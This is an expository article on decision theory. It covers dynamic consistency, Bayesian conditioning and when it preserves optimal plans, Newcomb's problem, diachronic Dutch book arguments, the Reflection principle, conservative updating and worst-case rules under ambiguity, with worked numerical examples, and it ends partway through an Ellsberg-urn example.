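# Dynamic consistency and reflective stability for agents that revise their beliefs while acting

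## Plans, beliefs and kinds of regret

In decision theory, an agent is dynamically consistent if it picks the plan it thinks best and still thinks that plan best at every later point it reaches, given what it has learned by then. Reflective stability is a related property that applies to features of an agent's design, such as its decision rule. A feature is reflectively stable if the agent, when free to redesign itself or build a successor, would approve only designs that keep the feature.

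People are often dynamically inconsistent because their tastes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who means to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes to save, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. The economist Robert Strotz studied such cases in the 1950s. In the problems that follow, the agent's tastes stay fixed but its beliefs change, so it may learn something that makes it want to depart from its plan.

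### Trees, plans and updating

Decision theorists describe a single choice by listing the acts open to the agent, the states of the world that matter, and the outcome of each act in each state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, takes the choice whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The state that matters is whether the boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200 for the agent, a year on an unsound one 20, and a year at home 100 either way, where utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. She also has a probability for each state. This is her degree of belief, or credence, and here it is 0.5 that the boat is sound. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by these probabilities:

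EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A in S), summed over the states S.

Sailing comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying, so she should sail.

Philosophers disagree somewhat about why degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two defences. The pragmatic defence is that an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will have inconsistent or self-defeating preferences. The other, which James Joyce developed, appeals to accuracy. The arguments about plans mostly assume the rules and concern what happens when evidence comes in.

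Thoma's example contains no evidence, so suppose we add a surveyor who inspects the boat before the agent decides. He approves 80% of sound boats and 20% of unsound ones. The problem now has a temporal order, which a decision tree can show. The tree starts with the surveyor's report and splits into two branches, approval and disapproval. Each branch leads to a choice point, where the agent sails or stays, and each option has outcomes that depend on the state of the hull.

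A plan (or policy) specifies what the agent does at every choice point, for every piece of evidence it might have by then. The boat problem has four possible plans.

| Plan | If the surveyor approves | If he disapproves | Expected utility before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sail | sail | sail | 110 |
| Always stay | stay | stay | 100 |
| Follow the surveyor | sail | stay | 132 |
| Defy the surveyor | stay | sail | 78 |

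The agent gives probability 0.4 to the boat being sound and the surveyor approving it, 0.1 to the boat being unsound and the surveyor approving it, and 0.5 to the surveyor disapproving, in which case she stays at home. The expected value of following his advice is therefore 0.4 × 200 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 132. These judgements are *ex ante*, made before the evidence arrives. To make a judgement *ex post*, after the evidence arrives, she needs a way to revise her beliefs.

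The standard way is conditioning, or updating by Bayes' rule. On learning E, the agent's new probability for a hypothesis H is her old probability for H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The rule applies when learning means becoming certain of something to which she had given a positive probability. If the surveyor approves, her probability that the boat is sound rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and sailing is now worth 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 = 164, which is more than 100. If he disapproves, her probability falls to 0.2, and sailing is worth only 56. In either case, she wants to do what the best plan prescribes.

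An agent is dynamically consistent, in the exact sense, if the plan that is best ex ante is still best by its own updated judgement at each later point it reaches. The boat case satisfies this condition because the agent updates by conditioning. If the same person habitually ignored bad news, she would still put the chance of a sound boat at 0.5 after an unfavourable report. She would then value sailing at 110 and set off. Her tastes would not have changed, but she would have abandoned a plan she valued at 132 and acted as if she had chosen to sail whatever the surveyor reported. Conditioning protects the plan in the original case, which is an instance of a general result that holds only under certain conditions.

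The definition of a plan assumes that the agent can list beforehand everything she might learn. If the surveyor tells her that the boat is stolen, and she had never considered that possibility, then none of her plans covers the case and the definition cannot be applied to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such unawareness as a challenge to every existing normative theory of choice, including expected utility theory.

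### What regret can mean

Suppose the surveyor approves, the agent sails, and the boat leaks. She ends up with 20 when she could have had 100, and she wishes she had stayed at home. In one ordinary sense, she regrets her choice. But she had put the chance of a leak at one in five and judged the gamble worth taking, and with the same information she would make the same judgment again. Her regret is disappointment at bad luck, and it gives her no reason to revise her beliefs or her way of choosing.

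An agent can still take disappointment into account when making a decision. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery of 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. One explanation is that winning nothing hurts more when one has turned down a certainty. An agent who cares about this disappointment can assign the outcome a lower utility. Thoma reports that a rule of Joyce's would require this, because it says that the description of an outcome should include any circumstance that makes a difference to the agent's preferences. Allowing too much redescription is dangerous, however. Thoma points out that if outcomes may be described as finely as one likes, redescription can remove any apparent cycle of preferences. It could also remove an apparent failure to follow a plan, if "sailing after having planned to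 stay" may count as a new outcome with its own utility.

Foreseeable regret is a more serious matter. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes from Edith Piaf's song the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. The regret he means is a later judgement, on better information, that some alternative was the better choice. For the maxim to be plausible the alternative has to be one that the agent can name in advance. Someone who splits a stake between two horses knows that after the race she will wish she had put everything on the winner, but she cannot tell now which horse that will be, and nothing is wrong with hedging. It is different if she already knows that tomorrow, whatever she learns overnight, she will rank option B above the option A that she is about to take. Then she has tomorrow's verdict in hand and is acting against it. (Arntzenius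 gives the maxim an exact form, Desire Reflection, which equates the present desirability of an option with the expected value of its future desirability.)

A predictable change of taste does not by itself break the maxim. Arntzenius allows that a person may prefer bananas to oranges today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she breaks the maxim if she now prefers a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch, because the two preferences conflict over the same event.

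Regret can also mean wanting to abandon a plan after getting new evidence. The sailor who shrugs off the report regrets her plan in this sense, which makes her dynamically inconsistent. This kind of regret concerns a choice the agent has yet to make, and she may not expect to feel it. A change of intention that the plan provided for is not regret in this sense. Someone who planned to sail to the Caribbean unless the survey was bad, and who unpacks when it is, no longer intends to sail but is still following her plan.

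The stock example in this literature, Ulysses and the sirens, shows how easy it is to confuse a change in desire with a change in belief. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home. He predicts that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he orders the crew to tie him to the mast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hold that he chooses well at the time but is not a model of rationality over time, because he has to treat his future self as an opponent. The song changes his desires without giving him evidence that the island is a better place to live than Ithaca. If he could foresee that it would give him such evidence, tying himself up would be much harder to defend.

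Foreseeable regret and the wish to abandon a plan bear on rationality, but disappointment does not. In the first two, an agent whose wants stay constant makes conflicting judgements about the same options, and at least one of those judgements, or the step between them, needs a defence. Disappointment requires no such conflict, since it can come from a bad outcome alone, such as a boat that turns out to leak.

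### Two formulas for the value of an act

The expected utility formula above gives each state the same probability whatever the agent does. This is harmless for the boat, since living on it does not affect whether the hull is sound. But it fails in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, where a student reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities have to depend on the act, and there are two main proposals about how.

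Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities. An agent should choose the act on condition of which the expected outcome is best:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × U(O), summed over the outcomes O,

where Cr(O | A) is the agent's credence in the outcome given that she performs the act. The student's credence in passing is higher given that he studies, and studying wins if the gain outweighs the effort.

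A conditional probability, however, registers evidence of every kind. If a coin has an unknown bias and lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads next time, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) is meant to count only what an act brings about. In the version that Arntzenius takes from David Lewis, the agent first lists the possible causal situations K, each of which settles how outcomes depend causally on her acts. She works out the value of the act within each situation and then averages:

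CU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(O | A and K) × U(O)], where the outer sum is over the situations K and the inner sum is over the outcomes O.

The important term is Cr(K), the agent's credence that she is in situation K. It is not conditional on the act, because the act cannot influence which situation she is in. For the student, the situations might be that he will pass only if he studies, that he will pass regardless, and that he will fail regardless. If he gives enough credence to the first, CDT also favours studying.

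### Newcomb's problem

In most decisions the two formulas favour the same act. Robert Nozick published the classic exception in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. Nozick's version has a thousand dollars in one box and possibly a million in the other, but Arntzenius uses smaller sums to simplify the arithmetic. In his version, Mary may take and keep the contents of box A alone or of both boxes A and B. Box B holds $1. A predictor has already put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take A alone, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Mary thinks he is 90% reliable whichever choice she makes, and her utility equals the number of dollars she receives.

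| | Box A holds $10 | Box A is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take A alone | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

By the evidential formula, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so Mary should leave the dollar. The same conclusion holds for much less reliable predictors. With reliability r, the two values are 10r and 11 − 10r, so taking A alone is worth more whenever r is above 0.55.

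In the causal formula, the relevant situations are the two possible contents of box A, which Mary can no longer affect. Let p be her credence that A contains the $10. Taking A alone is worth 10p, and taking both boxes is worth 10p + 1. Taking both is better by exactly 1, whatever p is and whatever A holds.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so fare better. By Mary's own estimates, they would average $9, while people who take both would average $2. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, since anyone who finds $10 in box A and leaves the other dollar behind could have had $11. The same structure appears outside science fiction, wherever an attractive act is a symptom of a bad condition that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions medical examples and the Prisoner's Dilemma between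 two people who know that they think alike, where each player's cooperation is a sign of the other's but has no effect on it.

Mary's own choice is evidence about box A, whereas the sailor's evidence about the hull comes entirely from the surveyor, not from her choice to sail. This difference matters for everything said so far about plans. It is not obvious that an agent who updates perfectly can always avoid foreseeable regret when her choice is itself evidence, or that the answer is the same for EDT and CDT.

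Making a choice can also change an agent's beliefs. Once Mary is sure that she will take both boxes, she should be fairly sure that A is empty. This does not change the causal ranking of her options, but in other problems such a change in belief can reverse the ranking. As *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* argues, "maximise expected utility" is then incomplete advice, because it does not specify what the agent should do with information about how carrying out an option would change its expected utility.

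Some causal decision theorists grant that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to take one box, but insist that taking one box is still irrational when the time comes. On that view, the best policy to have differs from the best act to perform, and an agent that adopts the policy will later see that it could gain money by abandoning it. This leaves open whether committing to the policy in advance settles what the agent should do, or whether the agent still needs a reason to keep to it once the boxes are in front of it.

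## When Bayesian updating keeps a plan optimal

The sailor keeps to her plan after the surveyor's report because she updates by conditioning. A simple bet makes the general result behind her case easier to prove. An agent gives probability 0.5 to a hypothesis H. It will see a signal, positive or negative, which is correct 80% of the time whether H is true or false. It can then take a bet that wins 10 if H is true and loses 24 if H is false, or decline and get nothing. Its utility equals the amount it wins or loses.

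### Splitting a plan into branches

Before the signal arrives, the agent gives probability 0.4 to a positive signal with H true and 0.1 to a positive signal with H false. The plan of betting only on a positive signal is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 24 = 1.6. After a positive signal, conditioning raises the probability of H to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 24 = 3.2. Since a positive signal has probability 0.5, the plan's value before the signal is half of this, or 1.6, as calculated above. After a negative signal, the probability of H is 0.2 and the bet is worth −17.2, so also betting in that case would reduce the plan's value by half of 17.2, or 8.6.

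| Plan | Share from the positive branch | Share from the negative branch | Value before the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet only on a positive signal | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet | 1.6 | −8.6 | −7 |
| Bet only on a negative signal | 0 | −8.6 | −8.6 |

The value of each plan is a sum of two shares, and each share depends only on what the agent does after that signal. The same holds for any number of signals. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several pieces of evidence E, each with positive probability, and let π(E) be the act that plan π prescribes after E. Then

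EU(π) = Σ<sub>E</sub> Σ<sub>S</sub> P(S and E) × U(π(E) in S)

= Σ<sub>E</sub> P(E) × [Σ<sub>S</sub> P(S | E) × U(π(E) in S)].

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability, since P(S and E) equals P(E) × P(S | E). The bracket is the expected utility of the act π(E) under the agent's probabilities after conditioning on E. Changing the act in one branch changes only that branch's bracket. An agent that picks the best act after each piece of evidence therefore maximises every term of the sum, and so the sum itself.

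The converse also holds. If a plan prescribes an act after E, and some alternative is better by an amount d under the updated probabilities, then substituting the alternative would raise the plan's value by P(E) × d, so the plan was not the best one. Apart from ties, then, the plan that is best at the outset prescribes exactly the acts that a conditioning agent will want to perform after updating.

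If the agent learns and acts several times, the argument works backwards from the end of the tree. Here π(E) is all of the plan that remains after E, and each bracket in the sum splits again over the evidence still to come. Conditioning on E and later on F gives the same probabilities as conditioning on both at once, so the agent evaluates its options at each point with the same probabilities the sum uses. The proof does not cover points the agent gave probability zero, because a bad choice there does not lower the plan's expected value.

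### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five conditions. If any of them fails, an agent that conditions may still depart from its plan.

- The agent's utilities stay fixed. If seeing the signal makes the agent more afraid of losing money, the U in the bracket is no longer the U by which it ranked the plans, and it may refuse a bet that it had meant to take.
- The agent maximises expected utility with precise probabilities. The sum averages utilities by a single probability function, and an agent whose beliefs span a range of probabilities may have no such sum to split. According to Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, preferences that are sensitive to ambiguity must violate either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.
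- The evidence forms a partition. The possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent becomes certain of the true one. Suppose instead that the agent hears of every positive signal, hears nothing when the signal is negative, and fails to register the silence as news. Offered a bet that wins 10 or loses 5, it still gives H a probability of 0.5, values the bet at 2.5 and accepts. Its best plan was to decline if it heard nothing, because silence means a negative signal, and given a negative signal the bet is worth −2.
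- The agent remembers what it has learned. If it forgets the signal before the bet comes up, it no longer knows which part of the plan applies.
- Payoffs in one branch do not depend on what the agent would do in another. Suppose that someone who can predict the agent pays it 20 after a positive signal if it would have bet after a negative one. Always betting is now worth −7 + 0.5 × 20 = 3, which beats 1.6. Yet when a negative signal arrives, the agent sees a bet worth −17.2 and declines. For the same reason, the probability of each piece of evidence has to be the same under every plan.

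An agent that updates by conditioning and then maximises expected utility ignores branches it can no longer reach, so it is a consequentialist in the sense used in dynamic choice. Under the five conditions, it loses nothing by ignoring them, because each such branch adds the same amount to the value of every option still open.

### Information that costs nothing

The sum also shows whether the agent should look at free evidence before it chooses. Without the signal, its best option is to decline, which is worth 0. With the signal it can expect 1.6. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will condition on it. Write EU(a | E) for the expected utility of act a after conditioning on E. Then

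Σ<sub>E</sub> P(E) × max<sub>a</sub> EU(a | E) ≥ max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>E</sub> P(E) × EU(a | E).

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side cannot be smaller, since an agent that waits can still perform the same act whatever it learns. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. For instance, if the bet lost 50 instead of 24, the agent would decline it even after a positive signal, so the signal would have no value.

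The theorem fails for agents that update in other ways. Suppose an agent offered the bet that wins 10 or loses 50 overreacts to a positive signal by raising its probability of winning to 0.9. It then values the bet at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 and accepts. By its own prior probabilities, a plan to bet after a positive signal is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = −1. If it foresees its overreaction, it should be willing to pay up to 1 to avoid seeing a free signal.

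### An agent that moves only halfway

In the original bet, an agent that underreacts might know that the signal is 80% accurate but move only halfway from 0.5 to 0.8 after a positive signal. At 0.65, it values the bet at 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 24 = −1.9 and declines. It therefore drops the plan it ranked first, even though it had anticipated that the signal might be positive. It also declines after a negative signal, so it always ends up with nothing and gives up a plan worth 1.6.

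This bet breaks even at a probability of 24/34, or about 0.71, so an agent that moved to 0.75 would have kept its plan. But for any updated probability other than 0.8, including 0.75, one can choose stakes that break even between that probability and 0.8, and the agent will then reverse its plan. Among agents that maximise expected utility at each point, only those that condition keep their plans for every bet of this kind.

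Underreaction does less damage than overreaction in one respect. Judged by its earlier beliefs, the halfway agent may fail to benefit from free information, but the information cannot make it worse off. After a signal, the agent values each option at the average of its values under the prior and conditioned probabilities. Suppose the agent would choose g without the signal but chooses f from the same options after it. Since f is no better than g under the prior probabilities, the agent can choose f only if f is at least as good as g under the conditioned probabilities.

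A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money however things turn out. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets come at different times. In the standard form of a bet, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the buyer pays q times the stake and receives the stake if the proposition is true. With a stake of 1, an agent that cares only about money regards a price equal to the probability it assigns to the proposition as fair, and will buy or sell at that price.

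The bookmaker knows how the agent updates but not which signal is coming. Before the signal, she sells the agent a bet on H for 0.80, refunded if the signal is negative. She also sells it a side bet for 0.075 that pays 0.15 if the signal is positive. Both prices are fair by the agent's prior. If the signal is positive, she buys back the bet on H for 0.65, which the agent now considers fair.

| Trade | Positive signal, H true | Positive signal, H false | Negative signal |
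|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the conditional bet at 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Agent sells the bet back at 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Side bet on the signal | 0.075 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Total | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

In general, the sure loss for a stake of 1 is P(E) times the gap between P(H | E) and the probability the agent adopts after learning E. If the agent overreacts, the bookmaker buys the bets she would otherwise have sold and sells the ones she would otherwise have bought.

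In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (2010) recalls writing the argument down in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was well known but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller then published it with his permission, and *Dutch book arguments and consistency* credits Teller's 1973 article with the first demonstration. Brian Skyrms later argued for the converse, that conditioning is enough to protect an agent from such strategies. Each bet that a conditioning agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero when it accepts it. Averaging over the branches with the agent's prior probabilities, the whole series also has an expected value of at least zero, so it cannot lose money in every case.

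The table also shows that the whole loss comes from selling at 0.65 a bet that the agent had valued at 0.80. The agent expects to lose this 0.15 half the time, so its expected loss is 0.075. The conditional bet and the side bet each have an expected value of zero under the agent's prior, so they add nothing to the expected loss, but they make it certain. The underlying problem is still that the agent values the same bet in two ways and could have known that it would.

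### Trusting one's later beliefs

Bas van Fraassen used a similar betting argument in 1984 to defend a principle that he called Reflection. It requires an agent to defer to the beliefs that it expects to have:

P<sub>0</sub>(H | P<sub>1</sub>(H) = r) = r,

where P<sub>0</sub> is its probability function now and P<sub>1</sub> its probability function at some later time. It is a principle about belief, whereas Arntzenius's Desire Reflection concerns the desirability of options.

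An agent that is certain it will condition on a partition, and that will know its own probabilities, automatically satisfies Reflection. In the betting example, it will have a probability of 0.8 for H exactly when the signal is positive, and its present probability for H given a positive signal is 0.8. The halfway agent violates Reflection if it knows how it updates. It will have a probability of 0.65 for H exactly when the signal is positive, but its present probability for H, given that it will have that probability, is 0.8. It would still pass a weaker test that requires only that its present probability, 0.5, equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have, which is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.5.

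Reflection is much harder to defend than conditioning. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, points out that memory loss, drugs and mental illness can all give a person good reason to distrust the beliefs she expects to have. Suppose the agent has seen a positive signal, gives H a probability of 0.8, and knows that within a month it will have forgotten the signal and drifted back to 0.5. Reflection would require it to adopt 0.5 today, discarding good evidence because it will later forget it. If it stays at 0.8, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on H for 0.80 now and buy the bet back for 0.50 in a month. The agent is therefore open to a sure loss of 0.30 even though it has reasoned perfectly well.

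This is awkward for Lewis's argument, because the two arguments use the same kind of betting strategy. If vulnerability to a sure loss does not show that the forgetful agent is irrational, it is unclear why it should show that the halfway agent is. Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to separate the good arguments of this type from the bad ones, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test because it makes the standard for coherence too strict and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By her criterion, the argument for the axioms of probability succeeds and the argument for Reflection fails, while the case of conditioning remains open. *Reflecting on Diachronic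 Dutch Books* (2016) argues that people who violate Reflection only appear to face a sure loss, because the argument considers too narrow a set of gambling scenarios.

### Where the fault lies

Christensen thinks a Dutch book matters because it is a sign of a defect in an agent's beliefs, not because the agent is likely to lose money, since hardly anyone meets a bookmaker who knows her probabilities. If one set of beliefs makes each of several bets look fair, and the bets together guarantee a loss, then something is wrong with the beliefs. This reasoning is harder to apply when the bets are spread over time, because people are allowed to change their minds, so beliefs held at two different times need not agree in the way that simultaneous beliefs should.

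He solves this by looking at what the agent is committed to before the evidence arrives. Suppose the halfway agent regards 0.65 as the reasonable probability to have after a positive signal. Then it already has grounds to consider 0.65 a fair price for a bet on H that is conditional on a positive signal. But its present probabilities make 0.80 the fair price for the same bet. The bookmaker can therefore sell the agent the conditional bet at 0.80 and buy it back at 0.65 without waiting for the signal. With the side bet added, the agent loses 0.075 in every case. This version of the argument does not require the agent to learn the signal correctly.

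The argument counts only against agents that endorse their way of updating. Being disposed to update that way is not enough. Christensen imagines someone who would become confident of a friend's success on hearing that the friend was trying to quit smoking, but only because the news would stir him emotionally. Today he has no inclination to bet on it. A person can also commit to a belief without endorsing it. In an example Christensen takes from Patrick Maher, a superior being offers a person eternal bliss if he comes to believe, by taking drugs for instance, that pigs can fly. Someone who accepts commits himself to a belief he thinks unreasonable, and he would not bet on it beforehand.

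This distinguishes the forgetful agent from the halfway agent in a principled way. The forgetful agent does not regard 0.5 as the right response to its evidence, and it can predict that its later probability will be the result of damage. Christensen therefore replaces the agent's actual future beliefs in the Reflection formula with the beliefs it would have if it applied its updating rule correctly to whatever evidence it receives. He is cautious about how much the argument proves. Nobody has defined the relevant kind of endorsement precisely, and a mismatch between a rule and a set of beliefs is not quite the inconsistency that logicians study. His argument also does not apply to an agent that moves halfway out of habit and disapproves of the habit, though that agent will still abandon its plan.

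Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, raises the more radical objection that it makes no sense to call a sequence of acts spread over a month irrational, because the sequence is not an option. In his view, a person's only options at a given time are the decisions she can make then, because only these are both within her power and settled by her present beliefs and desires. One can only ask of each decision whether it was reasonable when she made it. The halfway agent bought the conditional bet at 0.80 before the signal and sold at 0.65 afterwards, and each decision was reasonable by its probabilities at the time.

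Hedden compares the earlier and later selves of such an agent to the two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each self does what it judges best, but both would have preferred a different combination of actions. In one of his many cases with this structure, adapted from Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman signs away $50,000 to left-wing causes, knowing that at 60 he will cancel the effect by giving $50,000 to right-wing causes. In another, taken from Arntzenius and others, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and sends anyone who eats infinitely many of them to Hell. No single slice affects whether the total is infinite, so eating the next one is always better, and an agent who always does so goes to Hell. Philosophers hesitate to call the preferences in the apple case irrational, and Hedden concludes that a predictable bad outcome is not in itself evidence of irrationality.

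He makes an exception for agents that can bind themselves. If the nobleman believes that he will carry out whatever he now decides, deciding only on the first donation is a mistake, because he could have decided on a better sequence. In the betting example, the agent would do well to commit, before the signal, not to sell below 0.80. Anticipating the bookmaker's offers without committing may not be enough. Isaac Levi objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that a sophisticated agent would refuse the early bets. Refusing them spares the halfway agent a sure loss. But if the bookmaker is still willing to buy a bet on H, the agent will sell at 0.65 after a positive signal, and by its prior it still expects to lose 0.075.

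Hedden's objection is strong against the inference from a sure loss to irrationality. It does less to excuse the halfway agent, because he allows that a pattern of attitudes may be irrational for reasons that have nothing to do with sequences of acts. Such a reason is available here. If, after the positive signal, the agent still accepts that H began at even odds and that positive signals are four times as likely when H is true, then its probability of 0.65 conflicts with other things it believes at that same moment. His account does not touch the decomposition proof either. The proof shows that conditioning secures the best plan, which remains true whether or not failing to secure it is a fault. (The same view of rationality, as a matter of single moments, also bears on whether an agent has reason to stick to a policy.)

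### Axioms for updating

Economists start instead with an agent's preferences among acts, before and after it learns something, and ask which conditions on those preferences imply that it updates by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved the connection in a setting where probabilities are derived from preferences.

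An agent that maximises expected utility both before and after learning satisfies two axioms, dynamic consistency and consequentialism, exactly when it updates by conditioning. Let f and g be acts and A an event. Dynamic consistency requires that if the agent, before learning anything, likes "f if A happens, otherwise g" at least as much as g, then after learning A it likes f at least as much as g. Consequentialism requires that after learning A the agent is indifferent between any two acts that have the same outcomes throughout A.

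*Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) weakens dynamic consistency to allow for people who give new information too little weight, a tendency psychologists have observed since the 1960s. Suppose an agent thinks one option would be better than another if some event occurred. Under Kovach's axiom, Dynamic Conservatism, she must prefer that option after learning of the event only if she already preferred it beforehand. In his example, a person favours coal over alternative energy but concedes that alternative energy would be better if the climate is changing. The axiom lets her go on favouring coal after she learns that it is. If she had favoured alternative energy from the start, she would have to keep favouring it after the same news.

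The halfway agent fits this description. Before the signal it prefers never betting, worth 0, to always betting, worth −7. It also prefers betting only on a positive signal, worth 1.6, to never betting. Its initial preference pulls against its conditional one, and this is the kind of conflict in which Kovach's axiom lets it break its plan. He proves that an expected utility maximiser satisfies Dynamic Conservatism exactly when its updated probabilities are a mixture of the old ones and the conditioned ones:

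P<sub>A</sub> = δ(A) × P + (1 − δ(A)) × P(· | A).

The weight δ(A) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ between events. An agent shows confirmation bias if its weight is larger for evidence against the hypothesis it already favours than for evidence that supports it. For the halfway agent the weight is 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

A mixture of this kind also breaks consequentialism. After a positive signal, the halfway agent still gives probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the signal having been negative, so it would pay for a prize that it can collect only if the signal was negative. Kovach cites an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues in which subjects, including some who were neutral towards ambiguity, violated both axioms. He regards such violations as mistakes in individual choice but notes that they can be useful when people interact. For example, in a model by Lee and colleagues,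 a conservative listener can induce a speaker to send more accurate signals.

The halfway agent broke its plan because it ranked plans as if the signal were 80% accurate and then reacted as if it were less accurate. An agent that believed all along that the signal was only 65% accurate could react in the same way without inconsistency. Conditioning on a positive signal gives this agent a credence of 0.65. Before the signal, it values the plan of betting if the signal is positive at 0.5 × −1.9 = −0.95, so its best plan is never to bet, and it keeps to that plan.

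Noor and Yang (2026) state the general result in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, describing it as standard and tracing it to Ghirardato. It concerns an agent that maximises expected utility before and after a signal, and whose preferences before the signal cover plans that depend on it. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if one can describe it as conditioning on a signal process that it has in mind. Their proof splits expected utility over the signals, as above, and derives the process from the agent's prior, with P(ω and s) / P(ω) as the subjective probability of signal s in state ω. The result does not require this process to match the real one.

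The paper's own contribution concerns agents that have been told how a signal works but do not entirely believe it. Such an agent puts weight τ on the stated process and 1 − τ on some other process, and conditions on the mixture. If the other process is pure noise, with positive and negative signals equally likely, τ = 0.5 reduces a stated accuracy of 80% to an effective 65%. The halfway agent's reaction could therefore come from bad updating or from reasonable suspicion.

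Rare signals can help distinguish conservative agents from suspicious ones. Suppose that positive signals become ten times rarer, with probability 0.08 if H is true and 0.02 if it is false. The ratio is unchanged, so an agent that trusts the stated process still moves its belief in H to 0.8, and a conservative agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 still moves to 0.65. But the suspicious agent now thinks a positive signal probably came from the noise, and moves only to about 0.53. Noor and Yang compare this to a message from an acquaintance asking for money, where the request is so odd that it suggests a scam. They cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not completely confident in the information structure.

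An agent can trust a signal too little or too much. If the signal is 80% accurate, the agent that believes it is 65% accurate forgoes an average of 1.6 each time it faces the original bet. An agent that believes the signal is 80% accurate when it is no better than a coin toss does worse. It updates by conditioning, never abandons a plan and is not vulnerable to a diachronic Dutch book, but it bets on every positive signal and actually loses an average of 7 per bet, or 3.5 per signal.

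## Plans under imprecise probabilities

The decomposition proof assumed that the agent assigns a single probability to every event, but evidence often supports only a range of probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent that draws one ball at random knows that its chance of red is 1/3, but only that its chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg described such urns in 1961, and many people prefer to bet on the colors whose chances they know.

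### Ranking acts by their worst case

An agent can represent ambiguity with a set of probability functions, C, known as a set of priors. For the urn, every prior in C gives red a probability of 1/3. The priors differ in the probability b that they give to black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow gets the remainder, 2/3 − b. An act then has a range of expected utilities, one for each prior. A widely used rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, ranks acts by the bottom of this range:

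V(f) = min<sub>P in C</sub> Σ<sub>S</sub> P(S) × U(f in S).

With only one prior in the set, this is ordinary expected utility. With the urn's set of priors, a bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3 and a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0. If both bets also pay 1 on yellow, the order reverses, because black or yellow has a probability of 2/3 under every prior, while red or yellow has a probability of only 1/3 if the urn contains no yellow balls.

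The agent therefore prefers to bet on red when yellow loses and on black when yellow wins, which is the pattern Ellsberg described. No expected utility maximiser has both strict preferences, because within each pair of bets a yellow draw pays the same whether the agent bets on red or black.

### The urn with news

Now suppose the agent hears whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If it is not, the agent bets on red or black and wins the prize if it is right. The agent can plan to bet on red or plan to bet on black after hearing "not yellow". The table gives the chance of winning for three possible urns, before and after that news.

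| | No black balls | 30 black balls | 60 black balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan black, before the news | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Plan red, before the news | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black, after "not yellow" | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red, after "not yellow" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

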